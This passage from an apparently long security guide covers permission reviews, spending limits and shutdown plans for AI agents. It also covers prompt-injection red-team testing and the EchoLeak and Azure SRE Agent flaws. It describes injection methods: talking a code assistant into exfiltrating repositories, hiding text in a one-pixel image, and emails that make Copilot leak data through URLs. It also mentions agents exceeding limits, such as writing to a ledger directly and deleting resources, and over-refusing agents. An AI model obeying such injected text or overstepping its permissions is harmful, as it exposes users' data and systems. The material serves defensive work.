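| ledger:propose | Daily | Keep |
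| ledger:write | Three times | Remove |
| archive:read | None | Remove, and grant for two weeks at year end |
| payroll:read | None | Remove |

The payroll permission is easy to remove because somebody probably copied it from another role, and nobody will miss it. The archive permission is also unused, but the owner explains that the agent needs old invoices for the annual accounts. A review based only on 90 days of logs would have removed it permanently and disrupted the accounts in January. Granting the permission for a fixed period is safer than leaving it in place all year.

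The agent used ledger:write three times. Each time, the proposal tool had failed and the agent wrote its correction straight into the ledger. Using the permission doesn't mean the agent needed it, but an automated tool that kept every recently used permission would have kept this one. If a company had reviewed Kiro's role the same way in January 2026, it would have counted the December deletion as a reason to keep the right to delete.

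The opposite mistake is also possible, because the logs may not include every action the agent performs regularly. CloudTrail, AWS's main activity log, leaves out reads of individual stored files unless the customer turns on logging for them. The reviewer should check what the log records before concluding that the agent never reads a folder.

The owner of the data should also have a say, according to Michael Scott, chief information security officer at the data access company Immuta, in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He says a security officer can assess the risk of giving an agent a dataset but often doesn't know whether the business task requires it.

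After removing excess permissions, the company should monitor refused requests for a few weeks and keep a copy of the old policy so it can restore access if needed. Reviewers who fear breaking something they cannot quickly repair will tend to approve whatever permissions already exist.

### An agent's own identity and a user's identity

The invoice agent in the example has its own identity, and its permissions stay the same whoever is using it. This is simple to administer and suits an agent that runs overnight with no user present, but it causes problems when people with different permissions share the agent. Maya, a clerk, may read invoices and the ledger but may not propose changes to the ledger. If she asks the agent to propose one, it can, because the ledger system checks only the agent's permissions.

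In the other common arrangement, an agent acts with the rights of the person using it, as Kiro did. This solves Maya's case but creates a new problem with Daniel, the finance manager, who is also allowed to write to the ledger and read the payroll. His agent would inherit both rights, although it needs neither to match invoices. Scott thinks companies should treat agents as lower-trust identities for this reason. An agent may also complete a task in a way that nobody considered when granting the user's permissions.

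When an agent acts for a user, it should have only the permissions that both of them hold. If U is the set of the user's permissions and A is the set of the agent's, the agent should have U ∩ A.

| User | Agent relies on its own identity | Agent inherits the user's rights | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | invoices:read, ledger:read, ledger:propose | invoices:read, ledger:read | invoices:read, ledger:read |
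| Daniel | invoices:read, ledger:read, ledger:propose | invoices:read, ledger:read, ledger:propose, ledger:write, payroll:read | invoices:read, ledger:read, ledger:propose |

The overlap gives Maya no permissions she doesn't already have, and it keeps the agent out of the payroll even when Daniel is using it. If Amazon had applied the rule to Kiro, the engineer's unexpectedly broad role would have mattered less, as long as Kiro's own permissions didn't include deletion.

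For the rule to work, the ledger system needs proof of the user's identity from the company's login service. If it relies on the agent to identify the user, a confused or hijacked agent can claim to be working for Daniel. An agent that saves notes from Daniel's session and uses them in Maya's may also tell her things she couldn't have looked up, without triggering a permission check, because it already has the information.

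Agents that start other agents need the same treatment at each step. Scott says an agent should hand over only the access that the next one needs. A useful log entry names both the agent and the user it was working for. An entry under the agent's own identity doesn't show the user, but if the agent logs in as Daniel, it looks as though he read the file himself.

### Limits on spending, rate and irreversible actions

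Even a permission that an agent needs can be dangerous if the agent uses it too often, so a review should also set limits. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint, in which a research agent consulted a source that an attacker had filled with endless related topics. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10 and stopped only because the demonstration ended. A second agent had a call budget, a limit on how far it could follow related topics, and a circuit breaker, which halts a run when tasks start to multiply. It made one call and spent two cents. The source was simulated, and Forcepoint had not seen this attack used in practice, but the limits would work equally well against an accidental loop.

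Counting calls does not control spending by itself, because an agent usually sends the model its accumulated context at each turn, so later turns cost more. SC Media quotes an example from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of common software risks, in which the cost per turn rises from about $0.001 to about $0.50 by the hundredth turn. The total across many sessions reaches hundreds of dollars even though each request stays within its limit. OWASP's 2026 list therefore calls for caps on spending as well as on requests, according to Invicti, a security testing company. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports that Forcepoint recommends separate budgets for each key, user and team.

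The invoice agent might have a limit of 60 calls a minute and $100 a day, and a rule that it must pass a record to a clerk after three failed attempts. The rule about failed attempts would help most against the fault in Mandiant's case, because it would act before the cost had built up. Software outside the model, such as a gateway that every call passes through, needs to enforce all three, because telling the agent in its prompt to be careful with money is not enough.

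Churchill argues that companies need a spending limit that halts the agent, because the money will be gone by the time somebody reads an alert. He is right about an agent that can spend $50,000 in an hour. But a hard limit may also stop legitimate work on the busiest day of the month, and an attacker who can make the agent waste its budget can disable it until the next day. A company might reasonably set an alert at twice normal spending and a halt at ten times, with lower thresholds for an agent whose work can wait.

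Deletion and payment need a different kind of limit, because a single mistake can cause serious harm. The company can move these permissions from the agent to a separate process that acts only after a person approves. The approver should see exactly what will change, and preferably should not be the engineer who assigned the task and wants it finished. Backups that the agent cannot delete are worth having in any case.

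### Recording how to switch the agent off

The review ends with short instructions for stopping the agent. They should cover how to halt the program, which credentials to revoke, who is allowed to take these steps, and what else will stop working. Halting the program is enough for an agent stuck in a loop, but any temporary credentials that someone has copied will keep working until they expire. AWS lets an administrator block all of a role's sessions that began before a chosen time, and the instructions should include that step.

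An agent that borrows a person's role is awkward to switch off. If responders had disabled the role Kiro was using, they might have locked out the engineers who were trying to restore the service. Giving the agent a distinct identity, even when it acts for a user, lets responders disable the agent without locking out the user. Teams should test the shutdown instructions during a quiet period, when it is safer to discover that they also stop another system, such as payroll.

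### What a permission review misses

A permission review establishes what an agent may do, but an agent can still do harm within those limits. Every call the accounting agent made was permitted, as was every step in a Mandiant exercise in which testers persuaded a code assistant to copy private code to an outside account on an approved website. To catch this kind of misuse, Mandiant advises security teams to ask developers for records of the order in which agents use their tools and how much text goes in and out of the model. An agent that reads a database and immediately calls an outside service is worth checking, even if it has permission to do both.

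A list of permissions also leaves out any credentials the agent could find, so the reviewer has to check the agent's access rules and search the places it can read for credentials. In one break-in described by Help Net Security, the attacker searched the tables of a data warehouse for database credentials and administrator passwords. A fault in one of the agent's tools may also expose the agent's own key. Mandiant's testers exploited such a fault to recover a key that an agent used to look up service tickets. Anyone with that key could have used it without going through the agent.

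A review also goes out of date. If the invoice agent gains an email tool the day after a review, it will be able to read private data and untrusted text and send messages out. An annual review would not catch this for months. According to Scott, Immuta requires a review before anyone publishes an agent and before the agent gains a new integration. These reviews still miss changes outside the agent, such as a user's promotion or a new file in a shared folder, so periodic checks are also necessary.

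### Which team holds the results

A review is of little use to responders who can't find it. The division of work below is one reasonable arrangement, and small companies will have to combine some roles.

| Record | Who keeps it current | Use during an incident |
|---|---|---|
| List of agents, tasks and owners | Cloud platform team, with confirmation from each owner | Establish whose agent it is and whom to call |
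| Identities and effective permissions | Identity team | Estimate what the agent could have read, changed or deleted |
| Spending and rate limits | Agent's owner and finance | Judge whether activity is abnormal |
| Off-switch instructions | Agent's owner, who tests them with the platform team | Stop the agent and revoke its credentials |

The SOC should have a copy of all four that it can open when the company's main login system is down. The operations team needs one as well, for outages like the one at AWS.

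Often no department is clearly responsible for cost alarms. "Security teams rarely watch cloud billing dashboards", Forcepoint's researcher wrote in a post quoted by TechRadar, and finance staff rarely look at how an agent works. Sending an alarm only to finance is a mistake because theft can look much like a malfunction. In one case reported by Help Net Security, an attacker with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. In its first hour, that attack might well have resembled the accounting agent's loop.

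The person who receives the alarm can use the review to tell a loop from a stolen key. If the calls come from the agent's usual server while it is working on a known task, a loop is more likely. If they come from an unfamiliar address, or the agent isn't running at all, someone else probably has its key. When the answer isn't clear within a few minutes, it is sensible to halt the agent and revoke the key together.

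The record of permissions then shows how much work remains. If the accounting agent had only been able to read the billing databases, its owners would just have to deal with the bill and any backlog of transactions. But Churchill says it could also write to them, so somebody would have to compare the ledger with an earlier copy and check what the agent had changed during several thousand attempts to fix one record.

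## Prompt-injection testing: a red-team exercise on a code assistant

Mandiant's testers obtained a company's private source code through its own code assistant, which managed the company's code repositories and the pipelines that build and release its software. According to Help Net Security, the testers got the assistant to treat the exchange as an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant then cloned sensitive internal repositories and pushed the copies to the testers' account.

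The company allowed each of these actions. The assistant had to read repositories and push code to do its job, and the company had approved GitHub as a destination. But a rule that checks only the domain allows pushes to any account on GitHub, including a stranger's. The testers presumably supplied a token because the assistant's own credentials gave it no access to their account.

Help Net Security doesn't report how many attempts the testers needed or whether the company's security staff noticed. The exercise therefore shows that the theft was possible, but not how often it would succeed.

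The testers seem to have addressed the assistant directly, as an employee would. An outsider would first have to get into the company, but would then find an assistant like this useful. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns* quotes a Mandiant executive, Kutscher, on several engagements in which testers tricked their way in and then had the client's authorised AI tools carry out the rest of the attack, including stealing data and changing policies.

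Other tests by Mandiant used indirect injection. In one, the testers hid text in an image shrunk to a single pixel, so a person would see nothing but the model still processed the text. In another, a flaw in an application's access control let them store a malicious prompt in another user's profile, and the agent emailed private data to the testers every time that user logged in. A tester who only typed hostile requests into a chat window would have missed both problems.

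### How a test programme works

Testers start by listing forbidden actions, which should be specific enough for software to check. "Push to a repository outside the company's own GitHub accounts" is better than the vague "leak source code" because testers can tell from the logs whether it happened. Most of this list comes from the permission review.

The testers then look for everything the agent reads that somebody else can write. For a code assistant, this includes bug reports, code comments and documentation for outside software packages. They might, for example, hide hostile text in a bug report and ask the agent to fix the bug.

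If people can chat with the agent, the test should include conversations as well as single requests. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 models in which about 18% of single-message attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 73% of multi-message attacks. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did better in the longer conversations. Cisco tested models rather than companies' agents, but testing only single messages could easily be just as misleading for an agent.

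The exercise should run in a copy of the environment. In guidance for Mandiant on using agents in code pipelines, Czarniak (2026) recommends testing outside production with synthetic data, according to SecurityBrief US. Testers can put fake keys in the data and set up a dummy outside account to receive them. The copy also needs its own network limits, because test agents have sometimes left their intended scope and entered other organisations' systems.

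Testers repeat each test many times, and every run should start in a fresh session with the agent's memory reset. Otherwise, something the agent stored during one run could affect later ones.

An agent may write that it has noticed a suspicious instruction and push the code anyway, so testers score its actions. They also need to confirm that the agent read the hostile text, because a run in which it never opened the file does not show that it resisted the attack. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, chooses its browser tests so that the agent always sees the attack, and uses a program to check the outcome.

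Testers may also want to record whether the agent finished its ordinary task. Zorz (2026) says in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that some agents learn to quit whenever data looks suspicious, which stops the user's work along with the attack. Such an agent would have an excellent security score but be of little use.

The team repeats the test after fixing a problem, and should also repeat it after every change of model, prompt or tool. Even a change of settings can affect the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results for the older Opus 4.8 with and without extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason at length before it acts. Turning the setting off raised the attack success rate from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding tests but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in browser tests. A team that had tested only coding or only browsing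 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

### RAMPART, a tool for repeated tests

Microsoft released RAMPART, a free framework for testing agents, in May 2026. The name stands for Risk Assessment and Measurement Platform for Agentic Red Teaming (The Hacker News, *Secure AI Agents*, 2026). Its most mature tests cover indirect prompt injection.

An engineer writes each test in pytest, a common Python testing tool, and connects it to the agent through a small adapter. The test runs an interaction, and components called evaluators check which tools the agent used and what resulted. Engineers can combine evaluators with AND and OR, so a test of a code assistant might fail if the agent pushed code to an unknown account, or if it both opened a file of passwords and contacted an outside server. The company can set its build pipeline to reject any change that fails.

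Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) says engineers should write and run these tests themselves and treat failures like any other bug. An engineer who gives an agent a new tool can add a test for it in the same change. This is sensible because a security team that visits once a year won't know about most such changes.

RAMPART can run a test many times and compare the results with a threshold. In Microsoft's example, an action must be safe in at least 80% of runs, which would be far too lenient for a test of source-code theft. A short test is also unreliable. An agent that obeys the attacker in 30% of runs would still have about a 38% chance of passing a ten-run test that allows two failures. For an irreversible action, a team should probably run many more trials and investigate every failure.

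RAMPART is built on PyRIT, an earlier Microsoft tool for attacking AI systems. The Cloud Security Alliance found that PyRIT does not run agents, call their tools or check whether the surrounding system enforces its rules. RAMPART's adapter and evaluators fill part of this gap, but what a test can show depends heavily on what the engineer connects. If the adapter replaces GitHub with a simple imitation, the test can show that the agent tried to push code to a stranger, but not whether the company's network would have stopped the push. Some tests should therefore use the real access rules.

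### Success rates published in 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

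The security company Gray Swan, which ran the competition, later helped build a benchmark with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. Anthropic used it to compare Opus 5 with its competitors and found that Opus 5 was the most resistant. The comparison is more credible because the attacks came from outside Anthropic, though Anthropic ran the tests and chose to publish the results.

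*FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports much higher rates. It puts attacks into long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and counts an attack as successful if it works within five attempts. GPT-6 Astra failed in 7.6% of cases, and Grok 4.5 in 91.4%. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to publish alarming figures, but long tasks are closer to how companies use agents.

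OpenAI's tests used GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack other models. On scenarios outside its training set, GPT-Red succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-5.1, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). Its direct injections succeeded in only 0.05% of attempts against the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train its models since GPT-5.3, so GPT-5.6 Sol had already been trained on attacks from the model used to test it.

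| Test | Attacks | Success measured over | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Direct injections by GPT-Red | Each attempt | 0.05% | Not reported |
| Gray Swan benchmark, run by Anthropic | 1,130 selected indirect attacks | One attempt | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, run by Anthropic | 1,130 selected indirect attacks | Up to 15 attempts | 20.0% | 2.0% |
| PromptArmor | Attacks within long business tasks | Up to 5 attempts | 33.3% | 10.0% |

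GPT-5.6 Sol almost never failed in one test but failed a third of the time in another. Opus 5 did better in both tests that included the two models, so published results may help a company choose a model. They don't reliably predict how often the company's own agent would fail, because that agent has different instructions, tools and documents.

A model's results can also vary greatly between kinds of work. In Anthropic's tests without extra safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts when coding and 29.7% when the model was using a browser. The attackers and the number of attempts differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a company shouldn't assume that a good coding result applies to a browser agent.

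Without safeguards outside the model, attackers succeeded in 11 of 129 browser scenarios against Opus 5 with extended thinking. After Anthropic turned on a filter that inspects incoming text and another that blocks dangerous tool calls, attackers succeeded in none of them.

### Why one pass proves little

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 2% success rate, a tester who tries once has a 2% chance of seeing the attack succeed, while one who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of seeing it succeed at least once.

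| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

By the same formula, a tester needs 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from an agent that fails 2% of the time.

These figures assume that attempts are independent, but in practice they often aren't. In Anthropic's coding test, attackers made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 with extended thinking, and about 45 attempts (0.56%) succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, attackers should have broken about 27 scenarios, but the successes all came from 13.

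Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in one-fifth of an agent's tasks and never in the rest, for an average rate of 2%. If every task had that 2% rate, an attacker who made 50 attempts on each task would break about 64% of them. In this example the attacker breaks only about 20%, which is almost all of the weak tasks and none of the others. Testers should therefore report results by task as well as by attempt, to show which tasks need fixing.

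Attempts can also be near-copies of one another. Zorz describes a study in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology had two automated tools attack the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained a version of the model on each collection, then tested both versions against three attacks not used in training. At worst, the version trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately chosen weak tasks, but the larger collection gave the poorer defence in three of their four setups.

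They attribute this to the tools repeatedly rewording a few tricks that worked. One tool had passed a variety check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. If a company's 300 failed attacks use only five techniques, they are good evidence about those five but weak evidence about any others. The test report should list the techniques as well as the number of attempts.

An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. The same researchers trained agents to check whether each action served the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks.

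Anthropic points out that real attackers usually have fewer opportunities to learn, because they don't know exactly how the target works and repeated attempts may attract attention. But they can place one hostile text on a public page and wait for many agents to read it. If 50 companies' agents do, the attacker gets 50 attempts from a single text. These attempts aren't independent, since agents that use the same model and similar instructions are likely to react in similar ways.

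### Which agents to fix first

To decide where to begin, a company needs to combine its test results with what the permission review found about each agent's reach.

| | Small reach | Large reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Easily redirected** | Third: improve resistance, and refuse new permissions until it passes | First: cut its reach or suspend it today, then improve resistance |
| **Rarely redirected** | Last: leave it in service and retest after changes | Second: cut its reach, and require approval for actions nobody can undo |

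The second place is debatable because it puts an agent that usually resists ahead of one that often fails. Suppose a help-desk agent obeys 10% of hostile texts and can do $1,000 of damage, while a deployment agent obeys 0.5% and can do $1 million. The expected loss per attempt is $100 for the first and $5,000 for the second. A low failure rate may also rise with the next model or a new attack technique, and the deployment agent will keep the same access until somebody reduces it.

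The assistant in Mandiant's exercise should come first. The company could allow pushes only to its own GitHub accounts and block any token it had not issued. Czarniak's guidance also recommends short-lived machine credentials tied to specific repositories and branches. If the assistant's credential covered only the repository it was working on, an attacker could steal that repository but not the others.

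It is better to make these changes before trying to improve the model's resistance. Restricting destinations works against attacks that nobody has thought of, whereas extra training or a better prompt may help only against familiar ones. The restriction would inconvenience the developers who contribute to outside projects, and the company would have to give them another way to publish code.

After the change, testers should count attempted and completed actions separately. Suppose that in 200 runs the assistant tries to push code to a stranger 12 times, and all 12 pushes succeed. When the company restricts the destinations and repeats the test, the assistant again tries 12 times, but every push fails. The assistant is as easy to redirect as before, but the code stays inside the company. If a new model later raises the number of attempts to 40, the team will know that it is relying more heavily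 on the restriction.

Tests can also uncover mistakes in a permission review. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI set GPT-Red against an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red got the price of one item reduced to the floor of $0.50, had an expensive new item listed at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. A reviewer might well have accepted the price floor as a limit on losses. That floor is reasonable for a can of drink but almost useless for an expensive item. A floor based on each item's cost would have worked better.

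### From a failed test to the incident process

A failed test should become a ticket with a named owner, a deadline and a priority based on what the agent can access. The ticket should record the forbidden action, where the testers put the hostile text, the model and prompt versions, and the number of failures out of the total runs. It should also include the tool logs, because an engineer may not be able to reproduce a failure that happens once in 200 runs.

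The owner can close the ticket when the agent passes a repeat test that includes variations on the original attack. Microsoft recommends keeping such tests permanently and running them on every change, and suggests treating real incidents the same way. This would help fill the gap in CoSAI's prompt-injection playbook, which doesn't cover recovery.

SOC staff should also write detection rules. For the code assistant, they could set one alert for any push to an unknown account and another for any use of a token from outside the company. A rule that searches for the testers' exact words would be less useful, since an attacker can reword them. The testers then repeat the attack to check that the alert arrives and names the right agent.

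The same attack can serve as a rehearsal for responders. The testers run it without announcing the time, and the SOC must identify the agent, call its owner and halt it. In Mandiant's scenario, responders could revoke the assistant's credentials but not the attacker's token, which belongs to an outside account, so they would have to ask GitHub to act. Halting the assistant would prevent further copying but would not recover the code already taken, so they would also need to find and replace any passwords and keys in the stolen code. Timing each step is useful, especially the wait for somebody with authority to decide.

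Most failed tests are not incidents, because the testers had permission and used synthetic data. A company should open an incident if a test exposes real data or a working credential, or if it affects a system outside the agreed scope. Mandiant's exercise is a borderline case because the testers had authority, but copies of sensitive repositories ended up in an outside account. The client would be wise to confirm that the testers deleted the copies, and to replace any keys in them.

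When an agent already in service fails a test, somebody should also search its past logs for the same forbidden action. If the search finds a push to an unknown account that didn't come from a test, the SOC should treat it as a suspected intrusion. A company that finds a flaw in a product its vendor runs must report it to the vendor and wait for a fix, as with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Meanwhile, the company may be able to turn off a feature or restrict the product's access.

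### Whether testing can show that an agent is safe

No number of failed attacks proves an agent safe. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the common robustness tests as saturated, meaning that the latest models score too well for the results to be informative. Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

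Even with no successful attacks in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as 3/129, or about 2.3%, by the usual rule of thumb. That estimate assumes the 129 are a random sample of what agents will encounter, but Anthropic selected them by hand.

The objection is correct about safety, but testing can still help a company decide which agent to fix this month. If a test redirects one agent in half of its runs and another in none, that difference is useful even if both might fail against a better attacker. Small differences are less useful. In one of Anthropic's computer-use tests, adding a safeguard appeared to raise the attack success rate from 0.39% to 0.43%, but this was a single extra success in 2,800 attempts.

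Testing gives firmer answers about containment than about whether a model will obey hostile text, which is partly a matter of chance. A network rule that blocks pushes to outside accounts should block all of them, whatever the text says. Testers can skip the injection, attempt the forbidden push using the agent's identity, and check that it fails. A few such trials are more useful than hundreds of attempts to fool the model, provided they cover every route out and the team repeats them when the configuration changes.

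Approval steps need more trials because they depend on people. An employee who approves 40 harmless requests a day may approve a harmful one without reading it. Testers can include a forbidden action among the ordinary requests and see whether the approver notices.

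## Flaws in agents run by the provider: EchoLeak and Azure SRE Agent

A company that runs its own agent can rewrite the agent's instructions, reduce its permissions and search its logs. A customer whose provider runs the agent can do much less, and may learn of a flaw only after the provider has fixed it. This happened with two Microsoft agents, in June 2025 and April 2026. Both times Microsoft told customers they didn't need to do anything. The fixes required no action from customers, but they didn't show whether anyone had already exploited the flaws.

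### EchoLeak: how an email could extract data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only people inside the organisation can question it, but anyone can send them an email, and Copilot may read that email while preparing an answer. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could use such an email to extract data, a flaw they named EchoLeak.

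The head of the research team explains the attack in a post, Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. An outsider sends an employee an email with instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email as background material and follows the instructions, picking out sensitive information and putting it into a web address. The employee's browser contacts that address automatically while displaying the answer, which delivers the information to the attacker. The employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything, so the researchers call the attack "zero-click".

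Goldman's (2025) press article, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as scanning email in the background. But in Ravia's account, the employee has to ask Copilot something, so someone who never used Copilot was presumably safe.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products. They all depend on combining private data, hostile text and a way to send data out, which the Frontier Model Forum warns about. Microsoft had put defences in front of Copilot, including a filter for hostile text and limits on which sites the browser could contact, but the researchers got past them all. Their final route went through one of Microsoft's own services, so a customer's web filter might well have detected nothing unusual.

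The attack could expose anything in Copilot's working context, such as earlier conversations and the documents it had just fetched. As far as Ravia knew, administrators had no setting that would have prevented it. Copilot is supposed to retrieve only what the employee may read, so a permission review could still have limited the loss, for example by restricting an employee to one project's folders instead of every department's.

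A customer might have found the flaw with its own prompt-injection test, but probably not quickly, since Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. The customer would still have had to wait for Microsoft to fix it.

### What Microsoft fixed, and what it knew about victims

Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman that this was very slow for a flaw of this kind. Microsoft first tried to fix it in April and found further problems in May. Information Security Buzz dates the final repair to May, though neither account gives a day. Ravia's post is now dated 31 May, but Aim made the flaw public on 11 June, the same day Microsoft published its vulnerability record.

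Microsoft told Fortune that it had updated its products and was adding further defences, but didn't specify which part of the attack it had blocked. Gruss argues that the underlying weakness remains because agents process trusted and untrusted text together. On that view, Microsoft closed the routes it knew about, and another attacker could find a new one.

No customer is known to have lost data. Microsoft said that Aim had reported the problem before it affected any customers, and Aim said it knew of no victims. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, also reports no real attacks, but it cites Aim for this, and Aim's post relies partly on Microsoft, so the three accounts are not independent. Microsoft was best placed to look for victims but did not explain in its statement what it had searched.

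Customers could have searched any incoming email they had kept for messages written to influence Copilot, and any Copilot conversations they had stored for answers that drew on those messages. Neither search would be reliable, because the researchers' email read like ordinary instructions to a colleague and the researchers could also get Copilot to leave it out of the sources it cited. Finding a suspicious message would show that somebody had tried the attack, but the customer would need a record of the outgoing request to know whether it had worked.

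### Azure SRE Agent: watching from another tenant

Azure SRE Agent investigates outages and can repair them. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping live services running. According to Microsoft, the agent can work with a customer's storage, networks and databases, and customers can set it up to automate anything that Azure's command-line tool can do. Its commands and their output can therefore reveal a lot about how the customer's systems work.

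While the agent works, a Microsoft gateway streams its activity to the customer's staff. Anyone connecting had to present a token showing that they had signed in to a Microsoft directory. The gateway checked that the token was genuine but not that it came from the tenant that owned the agent, so someone with an account in an unrelated tenant could connect and watch.

Yanir Tsarimi of the security company Enclave AI found the flaw. SecurityV0 (2026), a security vendor that analysed his research, reports that a free account and a short program were enough to exploit it. The stream included users' prompts, the agent's replies and reasoning, and every full command and its output. In Tsarimi's test environment, the output included credentials for deploying live web applications.

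An eavesdropper could see what the agent did but could not send it instructions. They could use the agent's access only if it displayed a working credential or enough information to help with another attack. PointGuard AI's *A Token Gap Let Outsiders Eavesdrop on Azure’s SRE Agent* therefore overstates what the outsider gained when it describes the agent's privileges as "effectively leaked" to anyone who could reach the stream.

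PointGuard is right that controls inside the agent did not help, because the eavesdropper never issued a command. A prompt-injection test would have missed the flaw for the same reason. A permission review could have reduced what the eavesdropper was able to see, because an agent without permission to read a password could not have displayed it.

The customer had little chance of noticing an eavesdropper. Listening to the stream changed nothing in the customer's account, so its logs would show only the agent's legitimate commands. The evidence would be in the connection records of the gateway, which Microsoft ran. Only Microsoft could fix the flaw. A customer could have stopped using the agent, but had no reason to until April.

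A second flaw followed in August. Lutra Security's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's description, in which missing authorisation lets an attacker who already has some access gain more. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. Microsoft rated the possible damage to data and system operation as high, whereas the April flaw only exposed information. Limiting the agent's permissions might therefore have mattered more in August, though the published description is too brief to confirm this.

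### Dates and severity in the official records

Each flaw has a CVE number from the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. The EchoLeak details below come from GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database. The details of the April flaw come mainly from MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official CVE record. The scores use CVSS, a severity scale from 0 to 10.

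| | EchoLeak | Azure SRE Agent, April flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Number | CVE-2025-32711 | CVE-2026-32173 |
| Microsoft reserved the number | 9 April 2025 | 10 March 2026 |
| Microsoft published the record | 11 June 2025 | 2 April 2026 |
| Microsoft's name for the fault | AI command injection | Improper authentication |
| Microsoft's score | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| Score from the US National Vulnerability Database | 7.5 | 7.5 |
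| Exploitation known to CISA | None, as of 14 June 2025 | None, as of 3 April 2026 |

The scores differ mainly because Microsoft judged that each flaw could affect systems beyond the faulty component, while the US database lists the effects as limited to that component. For EchoLeak, Microsoft also judged that an attacker could tamper with some data. Press reports may call the April flaw either "critical" or "high". Both are defensible, because Microsoft labels it Critical on its own scale, but a score of 8.6 is High under CVSS.

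Microsoft's phrase "improper authentication" is also a little misleading, since the gateway did check that visitors had signed in. The *CVE-2026-32173* entry on cve.yack.one, a third-party vulnerability site, adds a second category, incorrect authorisation, which better describes the failure to check the visitor's tenant. Microsoft scored the flaw as requiring no privileges. This is reasonable because, although the attacker needed an account, anyone could create one for free and the victim didn't have to grant it any access.

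According to SecurityV0, Microsoft reserved the second CVE number on the same day it made the agent generally available. This is weak evidence that Microsoft knew about the flaw when it launched the product, because organisations that issue CVE numbers can reserve them in advance.

### A repaired flaw and the question of past access

Microsoft states in its advisory on the SRE Agent, reproduced in GCVE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), that the flaw "requires no customer action to resolve". This is correct because Microsoft had already repaired the gateway. Microsoft also states that users of the service have no action to take. This broader claim is true only if nobody had watched a session that displayed something sensitive.

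The advisory also lists "Exploited: No". It doesn't specify whether Microsoft searched its connection records and found no outsiders, or only received no reports of attacks. The difference matters because an eavesdropper would have left little for a customer to report. CISA's assessment, made a day after publication, doesn't describe a search of Microsoft's records either.

Even a thorough search can only go back as far as the logs do. Microsoft announced the agent's preview on 19 May 2025, in dchelupati's *Introducing Azure SRE Agent* (2025), but its advisory doesn't include the date the flaw appeared or the date it was fixed. If the flaw was there from the start and Microsoft fixed it just before publishing the advisory, outsiders could have watched for about ten and a half months. If Microsoft had kept connection records for 90 days, a search on 2 April 2026 would have reached back to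 early January and missed the first seven and a half months.

Customers fared better with another Microsoft flaw from the same spring, this one in the system that gives agents their identities. ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026) explains that someone with a role meant for managing agents could make themselves the owner of an unrelated service principal, add a password to it and then act as that identity. The security company Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March, and Microsoft had fixed it everywhere by 9 April.

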